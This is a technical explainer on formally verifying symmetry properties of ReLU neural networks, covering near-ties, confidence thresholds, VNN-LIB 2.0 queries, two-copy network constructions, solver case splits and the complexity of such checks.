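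A rule that must return "left" or "right" cannot be symmetric at such an input. If it returns "left", symmetry requires it to return "right" for the mirrored encounter, which is the same encounter. A rule could stay symmetric by returning "clear of conflict", which is its own mirror image, or by choosing between left and right with a fair coin toss. In practice, software often picks the first of the tied outputs. This makes the decision asymmetric even if the network's scores are perfectly symmetric, but it does little harm because both turns have the same score.

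Ties also occur at other inputs. A ReLU network's scores change continuously, so every path from an encounter where left wins to one where right wins passes through a tie. In an exactly symmetric network, the boundary between decisions is its own mirror image. In a trained network, the boundary and its mirror image usually lie slightly apart, and the decision for an encounter in the gap doesn't match the decision for its mirror image. A postcondition that requires every decision to transform correctly would therefore fail for almost any trained network.

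*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) explains that global robustness has a more severe version of this problem. Requiring every two nearby inputs to have the same class rules out all classifiers with a decision boundary, because some nearby inputs always lie on opposite sides of it. By contrast, an exactly symmetric network can violate the symmetry of decisions only when its top classes tie.

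### Three ways to handle near-ties

The ramp network with the weight of 1000.5 is a convenient test for three remedies.

With a tolerance, the property covers the whole square and holds for M = 0.5. But the 2M rule then requires a lead above 1, which is impossible, so no decision has a guarantee.

An **excluded band** removes the troublesome inputs from the precondition. If |x1 − x2| must be at least 0.001, the property holds with M = 0. However, one needs to know where to put the band, and the proof does not cover the inputs inside it. For an aircraft, a band around a bearing of zero would exclude intruders straight ahead, which a collision-avoidance system must handle. It would also miss the boundary between clear of conflict and weak left, which could lie anywhere.

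A **threshold** requires the decision to transform correctly only if the winning score leads by more than some amount L. For the ramp network, L = 0.75 works on the whole square, but a noticeably smaller value does not. On (1, 0.99976), the first output leads by 0.74, yet it still wins after the swap, 0.26 to 0.24. The threshold follows the network's own boundaries, so nobody has to locate them beforehand. For this network, it also guarantees decisions that the 2M rule cannot.

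A lead threshold needs only linear inequalities. For each ordered pair of outputs a and b, the solver searches for an input at which a leads every other output by more than L and y'_b* is at least y'_a*. With five outputs, that takes 20 searches.

### Confidence as the threshold

Classifiers often express their lead as a confidence. The softmax function turns scores z into positive numbers that add up to 1,

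softmax(z)_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_n)),

and the largest of these numbers is the confidence. In their 2024 study, Athavale and colleagues use it to define a general two-safety property. If x and x' satisfy a chosen condition, and the confidence at x exceeds a threshold κ, then both inputs must have the same class. For a symmetry, the condition would be x' = P_in x, and the class at x' would have to be the transformed class. An exactly symmetric network satisfies this version for any κ of at least 0.5, because two tied outputs cannot both exceed 0.5.

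The study covers global robustness and global fairness. Fairness requires that changing a sensitive attribute, such as gender, does not change the predicted class. If the network has two inputs for the attribute, one for each value, changing the attribute swaps those two inputs, so fairness is close to invariance under that swap.

Marabou cannot handle softmax directly, so Athavale and colleagues approximate it in two steps. They first rewrite softmax(z)_i as a sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−t)), where t is z_i minus the logarithm of the sum of e^(z_j) over the other scores. With n scores in total, that logarithm lies between the largest other score and that score plus log(n − 1). Replacing the logarithm with its upper bound gives a lower bound on the confidence. (The paper has the wrong sign before log(n − 1) in this bound, but the right one in its error formula.) They then replace the sigmoid with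 35 straight segments.

For a network with n outputs, the approximate confidence can fall short of the true one by up to (n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)², plus a small error from the segments. The main term is 0 for two outputs, about 0.17 for three, 0.33 for five and 0.5 for ten. To certify a threshold κ, the check must use κ minus this total error, and the soundness proof requires the approximate confidence to stay above 0.5. With five outputs, κ must therefore be at least 0.83. The paper limits the method to networks with two to five outputs.

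Athavale and colleagues tested four networks of up to 50 neurons, trained on public data about credit risk (German Credit), income (Adult), reoffending (COMPAS) and bar exam results (Law School). To test robustness, they varied the allowed input distance from 0.001 to 1 on German Credit. They found counterexamples at thresholds below 0.7 and proved robustness above 0.75. The other three networks passed at thresholds above 0.5, and each of those checks took at most 50 seconds. For German Credit, binary search took 45 seconds to find the threshold of 0.75, accurate to the nearest 0.05.

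The German Credit network passed for gender and age at a threshold of 0.5, and each check took about 11 seconds. The COMPAS network failed for gender at every threshold tested. For ethnicity, the solver returned counterexamples at 0.5 and 0.99, and proved the property at 0.999 after almost three hours. Running the network on a reported counterexample gave a true confidence of 0.969. As with M_min, these results give a lower and an upper bound on the smallest valid threshold, here 0.969 and 0.999.

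A property can also hold only because the network never reaches the confidence threshold, as Athavale and colleagues warn. Their German Credit result may be an example. They conclude that the network is robust "for all input distances" at a confidence of at least 0.75. Taken literally, this means that if any input had that confidence, every other input would be in the same class. But the counterexamples at lower thresholds show that the network uses both classes, so no input could have that confidence.

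The networks that mark the largest input would have the same problem. With ten outputs, a perfect answer of one 1 and nine 0s has a softmax confidence of only 0.23, so a threshold of 0.5 would exclude every correct answer. A simple safeguard is to find, for each decision that matters, at least one input in the region whose confidence exceeds the threshold.

### Later work on confidence

Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, replace the softmax approximation with a simpler one. If output i has a confidence of at least δ, every other output has at most 1 − δ. The ratio of two softmax values is e^(z_i − z_j), so

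z_i − z_j ≥ ln(δ/(1 − δ)).

Confidence can thus be converted to a lead in the scores before softmax, so the 2M rule applies. A confidence of 0.9 means a lead of at least 2.19, so a tolerance of 1.09 on those scores guarantees that no decision made with that confidence will change.

This approximation also admits some inputs with a confidence below δ, but Teuber and colleagues prove that it is always more precise than the one with 35 segments. With five outputs and δ = 0.99, the lowest confidence it admits is 0.96. They use it to compare two networks on the same input, such as an original and a version with some weights removed. They also confirm that two networks can have outputs within ε of each other and still choose different classes.

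In their 2026 paper, Athavale and colleagues weaken the property. In the 2024 version, a violation occurs if x has high confidence and x' has a different class, regardless of the confidence at x'. The new version also requires high confidence at x'. They argue that this makes sense if a person reviews low-confidence answers. Suppose the threshold is 80% and an aircraft's network advises turning right with 95% confidence when the intruder is on the left, but also advises turning right, with 60% confidence, when the intruder is on the right. This would not count as a violation under the new version, but it is acceptable only if some other system takes over in the second case.

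Their tool, TwoSafe, handles networks with up to 500 ReLU neurons and 561 inputs, while they report that the 2024 method is limited to 15 ReLU neurons. Teuber and colleagues compare runs on identical inputs, and Athavale and colleagues compare runs on nearby inputs, so neither paper covers rearranged inputs.

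## Specification languages for properties of two runs

A solver can check a symmetry only if the precondition and postcondition are written in a language it can parse. Most of these languages were first designed for properties of a single run, so the main concern for symmetry is how a language refers to a second run.

### Notation in textbooks and lecture notes

Texts on verification often borrow the notation of Hoare logic, a system from 1969 for proving programs correct. A specification has a precondition in braces, then one or more runs of a network, then a postcondition in braces. For the network that marks the larger of two numbers, the swap symmetry with a tolerance of 0.1 is

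```
{ 0 ≤ x1, x2 ≤ 1  and  x' = (x2, x1) }
    y  ← f(x)
    y' ← f(x')
{ |y1' − y2| ≤ 0.1  and  |y2' − y1| ≤ 0.1 }
```

Each arrow names the result of a run. The specification holds if the postcondition is true for every x and x' that satisfy the precondition. Adding a second run takes one extra line, and that line can call a different network, as is needed to compare a left and a right ACAS Xu network.

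Bollig uses a logic instead. It has linear inequalities, the usual connectives and quantifiers, and one special statement, N(x1, …, xm) = (y1, …, yn), which is true if the network N maps those inputs to those outputs. The lecture notes list permutation invariance and equivariance among seven example specifications, next to sorting, fairness and robustness. For two inputs, exact equivariance is

∀x1, x2, y1, y2: N(x1, x2) = (y1, y2) ⇒ N(x2, x1) = (y2, y1).

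The second run needs no new variables here because the statement can list the first run's variables in a different order. A sign flip needs a new variable because the arguments of N must be variables, not expressions such as −x1, so one writes N(z, x2) and adds z = −x1. A tolerance also requires separate variables for the second run's outputs.

With m inputs, the formula repeats the part after the arrow for each of the m! orderings. To show that an algorithm can decide such formulas, Bollig replaces every occurrence of N with a description of all its neurons, using fresh variables for the hidden ones. A formula that contains N twice therefore becomes a description of two copies of the network. Checking only the first swap and the cyclic shift requires only three copies, however many inputs there are.

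### VNN-LIB 1.0 and merged networks

The common machine-readable format for verifiers is VNN-LIB, which many of them use in the annual VNN-COMP competition. Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2023) describe its first version in *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet*. The network is stored in ONNX format, which is used to move trained networks between machine learning tools. The property is in a separate text file, written in the syntax of SMT-LIB, the standard language for general-purpose logic solvers. Their example is a cruise control network that receives a car's speed, the relative speed of the car ahead and the distance between the two cars. The property limits the acceleration the network may suggest.

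Version 1.0 assumes one network with one input and one output, each of which can be an array of numbers, so a query cannot refer to a second run. Users worked around this by building a new ONNX file with two copies of the network. For the swap, the merged file would take x1 and x2, feed (x1, x2) to one copy and (x2, x1) to the other, and return four outputs. A query can then describe the merged file as a single network, and an ordinary verifier can check it.

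Roy and colleagues object that merging prevents the solver from sharing bounds between the copies, and that the file the solver checks is no longer the file people deploy. The solver receives one wide network with nothing to indicate that its two halves have the same weights, so it may calculate a range for every hidden neuron in one half and then repeat the calculation in the other. Merging also moves the swap from the query into the model file. Someone who reads only the query can't tell which symmetry it concerns, or notice if the person who merged the copies wired the inputs wrongly.

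Version 1.0 is inconsistent about how inputs are numbered. For arrays with several dimensions, Demarchi and colleagues allow either one index per dimension or a single running number. They describe the running number as row-major, meaning that it counts along each row in turn, but their formula counts down the columns. Counting from 0 in a table with two rows and three columns, the first entry of the second row should be number 3, but the formula gives 1. This mistake would make a permutation property exchange the wrong inputs.

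### A complete query in VNN-LIB 2.0

Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced a version that supports several networks in one query. Roy and colleagues set out its theory in May 2026. The swap property becomes:

```
(vnnlib-version <2.0>)

(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X  real [2])
  (declare-output Y  real [2]))

(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input  Xs real [2])
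  (declare-output Ys real [2]))

(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.0) (<= X[0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] 0.0) (<= X[1] 1.0)))

(assert (== Xs[0] X[1]))
(assert (== Xs[1] X[0]))

(assert (or (> (- Ys[0] Y[1]) 0.1)
            (> (- Y[1] Ys[0]) 0.1)
            (> (- Ys[1] Y[0]) 0.1)
            (> (- Y[0] Ys[1]) 0.1)))
```

The first line gives the version of the language. The next three lines declare a network f with an input X and an output Y, each a list of two real numbers. These names need not match any names in the model file. The command that starts the solver links f to a particular file. Names can contain underscores but not hyphens, although one of the paper's examples has a network called "f-copy". The declared shape must match the file, so if the file stores an input as a table with one row, [2] becomes [1,2] and X[0] becomes X[0,0].

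The declaration of g represents the second run. The line `(equal-to f)` means that g is the same model as f, and the solver must receive the same file for both. Two different files that compute the same function do not qualify.

The first two assertions put both components of X between 0 and 1. Indices start at 0, so X[0] is x1. Xs is a separate variable, and only the two equations tie it to X. For a sign flip, the right-hand side would be `(- X[1])`, and a normalisation offset would add a term to the equation. Xs doesn't need its own bounds because they follow from the equations. A solver that relies on explicit bounds for each variable might still need them, and adding them is harmless because swapping the components of any point in the box gives another point in the box.

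The last assertion is the negated postcondition, with its four alternatives joined by "or".

### What "satisfiable" means

A query is satisfiable if some choice of values for the declared inputs makes every assertion true. Because the last assertion describes a violation, "satisfiable" means that the symmetry fails, and "unsatisfiable" means that it holds throughout the box. Bollig uses "satisfiable" with the opposite meaning. There the formula states the property itself, with no free variables, so it is satisfiable exactly when the network has the property.

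The query is unsatisfiable with the exact ramps of Mukhopadhyay and colleagues but satisfiable with the weight of 1000.5. In the second case, a solver could return X = (1, 1) and Xs = (1, 1), where Ys[0] − Y[1] is 0.5 and the first alternative is true.

Two mistakes produce a plausible query that checks the wrong property. If the user forgets the negation and asserts the four inequalities with ≤ 0.1, "satisfiable" means only that the symmetry holds for at least one input, which is true of almost any network. If the user omits the equations between Xs and X, the two inputs vary independently, so the solver could choose (0.5, 0) for both and report a violation for a perfectly symmetric network.

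It's also worth running the query once without its last assertion, to catch a precondition that no input satisfies. The result should be satisfiable.

VNN-LIB 2.0 has no quantifiers. The solver always searches for one set of inputs that satisfies the constraints, which suits symmetry because a single pair of runs can refute it. Some properties in Bollig's logic do not fit this pattern. For example, "every possible output comes from some input" has one quantifier inside another, and no finite set of runs can refute it directly.

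### Telling the solver that the networks match

The `equal-to` line restores the information that merging hid. In the swap query, both inputs range over the same box, so any bound the solver computes for a hidden neuron in the first run also holds for that neuron in the second, and the solver can reuse it. Roy and colleagues expect this kind of sharing to improve efficiency drastically, but they report no measurements.

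A second option, `isomorphic-to`, covers networks that have the same graph but different weights. Their inputs and outputs must have the same shapes but can have different number types, so the option also suits comparing a network with a lower-precision version of itself. It is the right choice for comparing the ACAS Xu network for a previous weak left turn with the one for a previous weak right turn. Both files must use the same version of ONNX's operators; otherwise, the solver should stop with an error.

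If a query needs a third run, for example to check a swap and a rotation together, the third network must also refer to f. It cannot refer to g, because g already refers to another network. This rule prevents circular references without limiting which properties can be expressed.

Neither declaration specifies how the symmetry maps hidden neurons to one another. On (0.5, 0), the neuron that computes ReLU(1000x1 − 1000x2) outputs 500. On the swapped input (0, 0.5), it outputs 0, and the neuron that computes ReLU(1000x2 − 1000x1) outputs 500. The useful match is between these two different neurons, whereas `equal-to` pairs each neuron with itself. A query can still express the useful match, because version 2.0 also has a `declare-hidden` line that names the values of a hidden layer. One could first check that the matched neurons agree, then use this to prove the property of the outputs.

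### Number types

Every variable has a type, and both sides of a comparison must have the same type. A query that uses `real` must use it throughout, and the solver may then ignore rounding, whatever number format the model file contains. Roy and colleagues included this option because many solvers already ignore rounding, and banning them would have been no better than ignoring the problem.

With `float32`, the solver must account for rounding in both the network and the query's own arithmetic, such as an equation with a normalisation offset.

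Such a query is only as well defined as the model file it refers to. ONNX has no formal definition of what its operations compute, and a working group that started on one in 2024, for a subset of ONNX, had not announced a release date by 2026. Roy and colleagues therefore define VNN-LIB relative to a "network theory", a list of what any model format must supply, including its number types and the function that each model computes. They checked the definitions for consistency in Agda, a proof assistant. This approach keeps the query language stable when ONNX changes, but it cannot fill gaps in ONNX itself.

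### Which verifiers accept such queries

In May 2026, Roy and colleagues wrote that the teams behind several leading solvers had committed to supporting version 2.0, and that VNN-COMP 2026 would use benchmarks written in it. They did not name the solvers.

A solver can support version 2.0 and still reject the query above. The standard includes a command-line interface through which a tool reports what it can handle, and it may report that it accepts only one network per query. This is meant to let developers switch to the new version without adding every new feature. According to Daggitt, upgrading a solver means adding a ready-made parsing library, adapting the code that reads the property, and supporting the new command-line format. None of these steps enables a solver to reason about two runs. Before checking a symmetry, it therefore helps to look at the tool's reported capabilities and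 merge the copies if it accepts only single networks.

### Building the property into the network

*Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) turns merging into a general method that uses a box of values and two small auxiliary networks. The input network maps each point of the box to the inputs that the property compares. The satisfaction network takes those inputs and the resulting outputs, and returns a non-negative number exactly when the postcondition holds. Both networks are hand-built rather than trained, so they express the property exactly. The solver receives a single graph, in which the input network feeds the copies and the copies feed the satisfaction network, and must prove that the graph's one output is never negative.

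Their worked examples include monotonicity, global robustness and fairness. Symmetry is not among them, but it fits easily. The fairness example comes closest, because its input network takes one person's data and produces a version for each value of a sensitive attribute. For the swap, the input network maps (x1, x2) to the pair (x1, x2) and (x2, x1), and the satisfaction network computes

s = 0.1 − max(|y1' − y2|, |y2' − y1|).

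ReLU neurons can compute this exactly, since max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b and |a| = max(a, −a). The exactly symmetric ramp network gives s = 0.1 everywhere, while the one with the weight of 1000.5 gives s = −0.4 at (1, 1). For the five outputs of ACAS Xu, the satisfaction network adds nine ReLU neurons to the 600 in the two copies and replaces ten alternatives with one number.

The advantage of this route over the VNN-LIB 2.0 query is that the graph's only inputs are the components of x, whereas the query declares Xs separately and relies on the solver to use the equations. But this route requires a solver that accepts general graphs, not just sequences of layers. Boetius and Leue name α,β-CROWN as a verifier that already did so in 2023. The objections to merging also apply, since the two copies are again in one file. The paper leaves experiments to future work and acknowledges that specialised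 techniques remain necessary.

One of its two versions of global robustness suggests another way to handle near-ties. The network has an extra output that means "not robust here", and two nearby inputs may receive different classes only if that output is the largest for at least one of them. A network could flag near-ties under a symmetry in the same way. One would have to check how often it does so, because a network that flags every input satisfies the property trivially.

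### Vehicle

Vehicle is a higher-level specification language than VNN-LIB. It treats a network as a function that a property can apply as often as needed. Symmetry can therefore be written as a short statement that, for every x in the box, each component of f(P_in x) is within M of the same component of P_out f(x). Users don't have to declare a second network or negate anything by hand. Vehicle's compiler translates the statement into queries about the network's inputs and outputs and passes them to a solver such as Marabou.

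The language also lets users write the ACAS Xu mirror symmetry in feet and radians and include the normalisation in the specification. The compiler then works out the constraint on the network's normalised inputs. This removes one source of mistakes, but the check still depends on whether the solver can handle two applications of the network.

### Networks as part of the specification

Some preconditions are hard to write as inequalities. For example, mirroring a picture of a "turn left" sign produces a "turn right" sign, so a network that recognises traffic signs should swap the two scores. The mirroring is simple to specify because it only permutes the pixels, but it is hard to specify which inputs are pictures of signs. A box of pixel values consists almost entirely of meaningless noise, and a solver may well return a violation there.

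Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, address this by allowing the specification to include other networks. Their main example is the rule that a driving network must brake whenever a second network, trained to recognise stop signs, detects one. They also point out that counterexamples far from realistic data have little value, and that another network could restrict the check to realistic inputs. Their language uses the Hoare-style notation with several runs, so it can express symmetry by running the same network on x and on P_in x. A third run, of a network that recognises real signs, would supply the missing precondition.

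The solver then receives a logical formula covering all the networks involved. Xie and colleagues built a prototype on top of Marabou and tried it on networks for traffic signs and handwritten digits. For a symmetry, the formula would contain two copies of the network under test as well as the recognising network, which makes the search harder. A proof would cover only the pictures that the recognising network accepts, including any it accepts by mistake and excluding real signs that it misses. The recognising network might also accept a picture but reject its mirror image, so the region would not be closed under mirroring. Requiring it to accept both pictures would fix that but would add a fourth run.

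## Checking two copies of the network with a standard verifier

A verifier built for single runs can check a symmetry if two copies of the network are merged into one, as people did for VNN-LIB 1.0. With a suitable first and last layer, the merged network is a sequence of affine maps and ReLUs, so even a verifier that does not support general graphs can process it. The symmetry then corresponds to a limit on the size of the merged network's outputs.

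### Building the two-copy network

Let f have n inputs, m outputs and N ReLU neurons. The two-copy network consists of three parts:

1. A linear layer maps x to the pair (x, P_in x). Its matrix is the identity stacked on top of P_in.
2. Each layer of f, with weights A and bias b, becomes a layer with block-diagonal weights. One copy of A sits in the top left corner, another in the bottom right, and the remaining entries are 0. The bias is b followed by b. The zeros keep the two runs apart.
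3. A last linear layer maps the two results (y, y') to y' − P_out y.

The output is d = f(P_in x) − P_out f(x), and the property is that every component of d lies between −M and M for every x in the box. This still takes 2m inequalities, but the network has only the original n inputs, because it computes P_in x itself.

Multiplying the extra layers into their neighbours eliminates them. The first weight matrix A becomes A stacked on top of A·P_in, and the output layer now includes the subtraction. The resulting network has 2N hidden neurons and the same number of layers as f.

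As an example, take

f(x1, x2) = (ReLU(x1 − x2), ReLU(x2 − x1))

on the unit square, where both inputs lie between 0 and 1. Swapping the inputs swaps the outputs exactly. Write h1 and h2 for the two neurons, and h1' and h2' for the same neurons in the second copy. The two-copy network is:

```
first layer (columns x1, x2)
   1  -1        h1  = ReLU(x1 − x2)
  -1   1        h2  = ReLU(x2 − x1)
  -1   1        h1' = ReLU(x2 − x1)
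   1  -1        h2' = ReLU(x1 − x2)

last layer (columns h1, h2, h1', h2')
   0  -1   1   0        d1 = h1' − h2
  -1   0   0   1        d2 = h2' − h1
```

The neurons h1' and h2 have the same weights, so d1 is always 0, and so is d2. A standard verifier does not compare rows of weights in this way, so it has to prove that d1 and d2 are 0 by other means.

The construction works for any signed permutation, since P_in and P_out affect only the first and last layers. An offset from normalisation goes into the first layer's bias. The construction can also compare two different ACAS Xu networks, with the first network's weights in the top left blocks and the second's in the bottom right. The combined network has 5 inputs, 600 ReLU neurons and 5 outputs.

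Mukhopadhyay and colleagues use the same block-diagonal weights but keep x and x' as separate inputs, with the equation x' = P_in x in the precondition. Either way, it is worth checking the finished network against two separate runs of f on a few random inputs, because a wiring mistake would make the verifier prove the wrong property.

### Linear constraints and case splits

*Reluplex* gives each ReLU neuron two variables, one for its input and one for its output. The weights become linear equations, and the box and the violation become linear inequalities. Simplex, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, can find values that satisfy them all. The only remaining condition is that each neuron's output equals the ReLU of its input.

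The solver ignores that condition at first, then repairs violations one neuron at a time. After five repairs of the same neuron, it splits the query into two cases, each linear in that neuron. In the active case, the neuron's input is at least 0 and its output equals its input. In the inactive case, the input is at most 0 and the output is 0.

Suppose the solver searches the swap example for an input with d1 ≥ 0.1. It might start from x1 = x2 = 0, h1' = 0.1 and h2 = 0. These values satisfy every linear constraint, but h1' should be 0 because its input, x2 − x1, is 0. Raising x2 to 0.1 fixes h1' but also raises the input of h2, so h2 must also rise to 0.1. This makes d1 equal 0, so h1' must rise to 0.2 to bring d1 back to 0.1.

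The solver repeats this cycle of repairs until it splits on h1'. In the active case, x2 − x1 is at least 0. The solver can derive from the equations that the input of h2 is also at least 0, so both neurons output x2 − x1 and d1 = 0. In the inactive case, both output 0. Neither case allows d1 ≥ 0.1, so this inequality has no violation. The other three inequalities need similar searches.

The verifier needs to split only unstable neurons, whose inputs can be positive or negative within the region. In the ACAS Xu experiments, splitting about 10% of the ReLU neurons often settled all the others. In a two-copy network, a split in one copy restricts x, so it can also settle neurons in the other copy, as happened with h2.

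The 2m searches can run in parallel. In *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) ran the alternatives of a robustness query on five machines, which reduced the time for their slowest query from 38,161 seconds to 9,145.

Marabou also builds on simplex and derives tighter bounds as it runs. Athavale and colleagues explain that it is sound and complete, and that it terminates if the activation functions are piecewise linear, as ReLU is. They copied the network by duplicating every variable and constraint, and they expect a similar encoding to work with virtually any neural network verifier. Marabou supports absolute values and maxima, so a single query can check whether the largest |d_i| ever reaches M.

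The constraints listed for Marabou include ≤, ≥ and =, but not strict inequalities. This matters for M = 0, because a search for d1 ≥ 0 succeeds immediately even on a perfectly symmetric network, where d1 is always 0. One has to check a small positive tolerance instead, but it should not be too small, because Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic. It resets its equations when the accumulated rounding error exceeds 10⁻⁶, and its paper acknowledges that this does not guarantee soundness.

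### Branch and bound on the swap example

Many other verifiers calculate guaranteed limits on each output, often by bound propagation, which calculates ranges for the neurons layer by layer. If the limits lie between −M and M, the property holds. If they do not, the verifier can test a concrete input. If that input does not violate the property, the verifier splits the problem into parts and repeats the calculation on each, dropping any part that the limits settle. This procedure is called branch and bound.

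Loose limits are a particular problem for symmetry because the output is the difference between two nearly equal quantities, and the verifier has to show that they cancel. In the swap example, d1 = h1' − h2, where both neurons have the input z = x2 − x1, which lies between −1 and 1.

**Separate intervals give a bound of 1.** Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1. If the verifier keeps only these ranges, it cannot rule out h1' = 1 and h2 = 0, so its bounds on d1 are −1 and 1.

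**The triangle relaxation gives 0.5.** This method replaces the bent graph of ReLU with the smallest triangle that contains it. For z between −1 and 1, the output y of each neuron has to satisfy

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ (z + 1)/2.

The last line joins the end points of the graph, (−1, 0) and (1, 1). Because both neurons have the same z,

d1 ≤ (z + 1)/2 − max(0, z) = (1 − |z|)/2,

which is largest at z = 0, where it equals 0.5. Exchanging the two neurons shows that d1 ≥ −0.5. The relaxation still allows h1' = 0.5 and h2 = 0 for the same input, because it does not record that equal inputs give equal outputs. It also needs the shared inputs. If x' had its own box and no equation tied it to x, the bound would be 1 again.

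**A split at x1 = x2 can reduce the bound to 0.** Where x2 ≥ x1, both neurons output x2 − x1, so the difference cancels. Where x2 ≤ x1, both output 0. To get this bound, the verifier must also express both outputs in terms of x1 and x2. With separate intervals, it would still report a bound of 1, because each output ranges from 0 to 1 on the side where the neurons are active.

Mixed-integer programming, which combines linear constraints with variables that must be whole numbers, leads to the same two steps. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, describe an encoding that gives each ReLU neuron a switch t, equal to 0 if the neuron is active and 1 if it is inactive. For a neuron whose input z lies between −1 and 1, the constraints are

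z = y − r, 0 ≤ y ≤ 1 − t and 0 ≤ r ≤ t,

where y is the output and r is the size of the input when it is negative. As Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, explain, a solver first lets such variables take fractional values, which gives a bound, and then branches on a fractional one. Here t = 0.5 allows y = r = 0.5 at z = 0, which reproduces the triangle relaxation and its bound of 0.5. Branching on t = 0 or t = 1 is the split at x1 = x2.

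The initial bound is much worse for steep networks. For the exactly symmetric ramps of Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, the triangle relaxation gives a bound of 999.5 on the difference. A split at x1 = x2 lowers the bound to 0.999, which is still too loose to be useful for outputs between 0 and 1. For the first output component, a second split at x2 − x1 = 0.001 lowers the bound to 0.

### Where to split

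A simple verifier splits only the input ranges. Suppose it divides the unit square into four smaller squares and keeps dividing any square that it cannot settle. It settles squares off the diagonal immediately, because x2 − x1 does not change sign there. On a diagonal square with side s, the triangle relaxation gives a bound of s/2. The verifier ends up with 22 squares for a tolerance of 0.1 and 1,534 for a tolerance of 0.001. It can never reach a bound of exactly 0, because every division leaves squares on the diagonal.

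Splitting on a neuron avoids this by adding the constraint x2 ≥ x1 or x2 ≤ x1, but a method that only propagates ranges through a box cannot use such a constraint directly. *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) combines the two approaches by cutting the input region along arbitrary hyperplanes, which in two dimensions are straight lines at any angle.

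Their method first computes lower and upper bounds on each neuron's input, both linear functions of x. It then chooses an unstable neuron and splits the input region into up to three parts. The neuron is active where the lower bound is at least 0, inactive where the upper bound is at most 0, and may remain unstable in the rest of the region. For a neuron in the first layer, the two bounds are the same, so two parts are enough.

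For each part, the method changes the coordinates so that the cut runs parallel to an axis, which lets ordinary bound propagation handle it. The method computes the new ranges by solving small linear programs that involve only the inputs and the cuts made so far. It then repeats the propagation in the original coordinates, using the now-known state of the chosen neuron.

Their worked example computes the maximum of x and y as x + ReLU(y − x) on the unit square, so its neuron switches between inactive and active along the diagonal x = y, as in the swap example. Bound propagation gives an upper limit of 1.5, although the true maximum is 1. Halving the range of x any number of times can still leave the neuron unstable. After one cut at x = y, the changed coordinates alone still give 1.5, because the box in those coordinates includes points outside the original square. Using the original coordinates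 with the neuron marked as active gives the exact limit of 1.

Hjort and Rezine compared their tool, DCut, on ACAS Xu with ReluVal, which splits input ranges. DCut needed fewer subproblems in 93.53% of the instances. In one instance, it verified 64 subproblems, while ReluVal verified 33,000. But DCut was faster in only 11.58% of the instances, because each cut requires solving linear programs. Hjort and Rezine do not guarantee that the procedure terminates.

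They tested the method only on the single-run ACAS Xu properties, not on symmetry. They suspect that it works best when a property depends on a strong correlation between some inputs. A swap may be such a case, but it is an open question whether the method would save more computation on a trained two-copy network than the linear programs require.

A trained network also has slightly different switching lines in the two copies, which can leave neurons unstable after a cut without loosening the bound much. Suppose training had produced ReLU(1.01x2 − x1) as the second output of the swap example. Then h1' switches at x1 = x2, while h2 switches at x1 = 1.01x2. After a cut at x1 = x2, h2 is still unstable on the side where x1 is larger, but its output there is at most 0.01. The cut therefore proves a tolerance of 0.01, which is also the smallest valid one.

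For a swap, as for the ACAS Xu self-comparisons, searching half the region is enough, because P_in and P_out both undo themselves when applied twice. In the half of the square where x1 ≥ x2, all four neurons are stable from the start, so the cut is unnecessary. A rotation of four inputs by one place does not undo itself this way, so each quarter of its region contains different pairs.

### The worst case

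No choice of splits makes every query easy. Sälzer and Lange prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies one set of linear inequalities and produces an output that satisfies another. *Reluplex* had already claimed this result, but its proof had gaps. The paper argued that one could guess an input and run the network to check it, but didn't show that a suitable input can always be written in polynomially many digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess whether each neuron is active, which takes one bit per neuron, and solve the linear program that remains. They also show that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

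Symmetry is not an easier special case. For any network g with one output, define

f(x, t) = min(ReLU(g(x)), ReLU(t)),

which a ReLU network can compute. If g is never positive, f is always 0, so flipping the sign of t changes nothing. If g(x) is positive for some x, then f(x, 1) is positive but f(x, −1) is 0. Checking whether f is invariant under this flip therefore also settles whether g is ever positive. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, list that question among the NP-hard problems that they study.

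Doubling the neurons squares the number of possible activation patterns (combinations of active and inactive neurons), from 2^N to 2^(2N). At a millisecond per pattern, a solver could check every pattern of a 20-neuron network in 17 minutes, but two copies of it would take 35 years.

Most of these patterns never occur. Twenty neurons in a single hidden layer with two inputs correspond to 20 lines in the plane, which divide it into at most 211 pieces. Forty lines give at most 821 pieces, about four times as many. Froese and colleagues give a bound of order n^(kd) for the number of linear pieces of a network with k hidden layers, at most n neurons in each, and d inputs. Doubling n multiplies this bound by 2^(kd). For ACAS Xu, which has six hidden layers and five inputs, that factor is 2^30, or about a billion. This is still far less than the factor of 2^300 that would result from squaring the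 number of patterns for 300 neurons.

The smaller factor depends on keeping d the same. In global robustness, the second input can vary separately, which doubles the number of free inputs and therefore the exponent. Even for symmetry, we can't expect a general method to be much faster than going through all the pieces, because Froese and colleagues prove that this approach is essentially optimal for network verification, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time.

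If the network is exactly symmetric because its neurons correspond in pairs, as in the swap example, the pattern in one copy determines the pattern in the other, so no more patterns occur in the two-copy network than in f itself. But this relationship is not built into a standard verifier, which may have to establish it one split at a time.

### Repeated work

For the same reason, a standard verifier does unnecessary work in bound propagation, calculating the ranges in both copies even where it could reuse those from one copy for the other. If it also stores the zeros in the block-diagonal matrices, each hidden layer takes four times as many multiplications as in f, while two separate runs would take twice as many.

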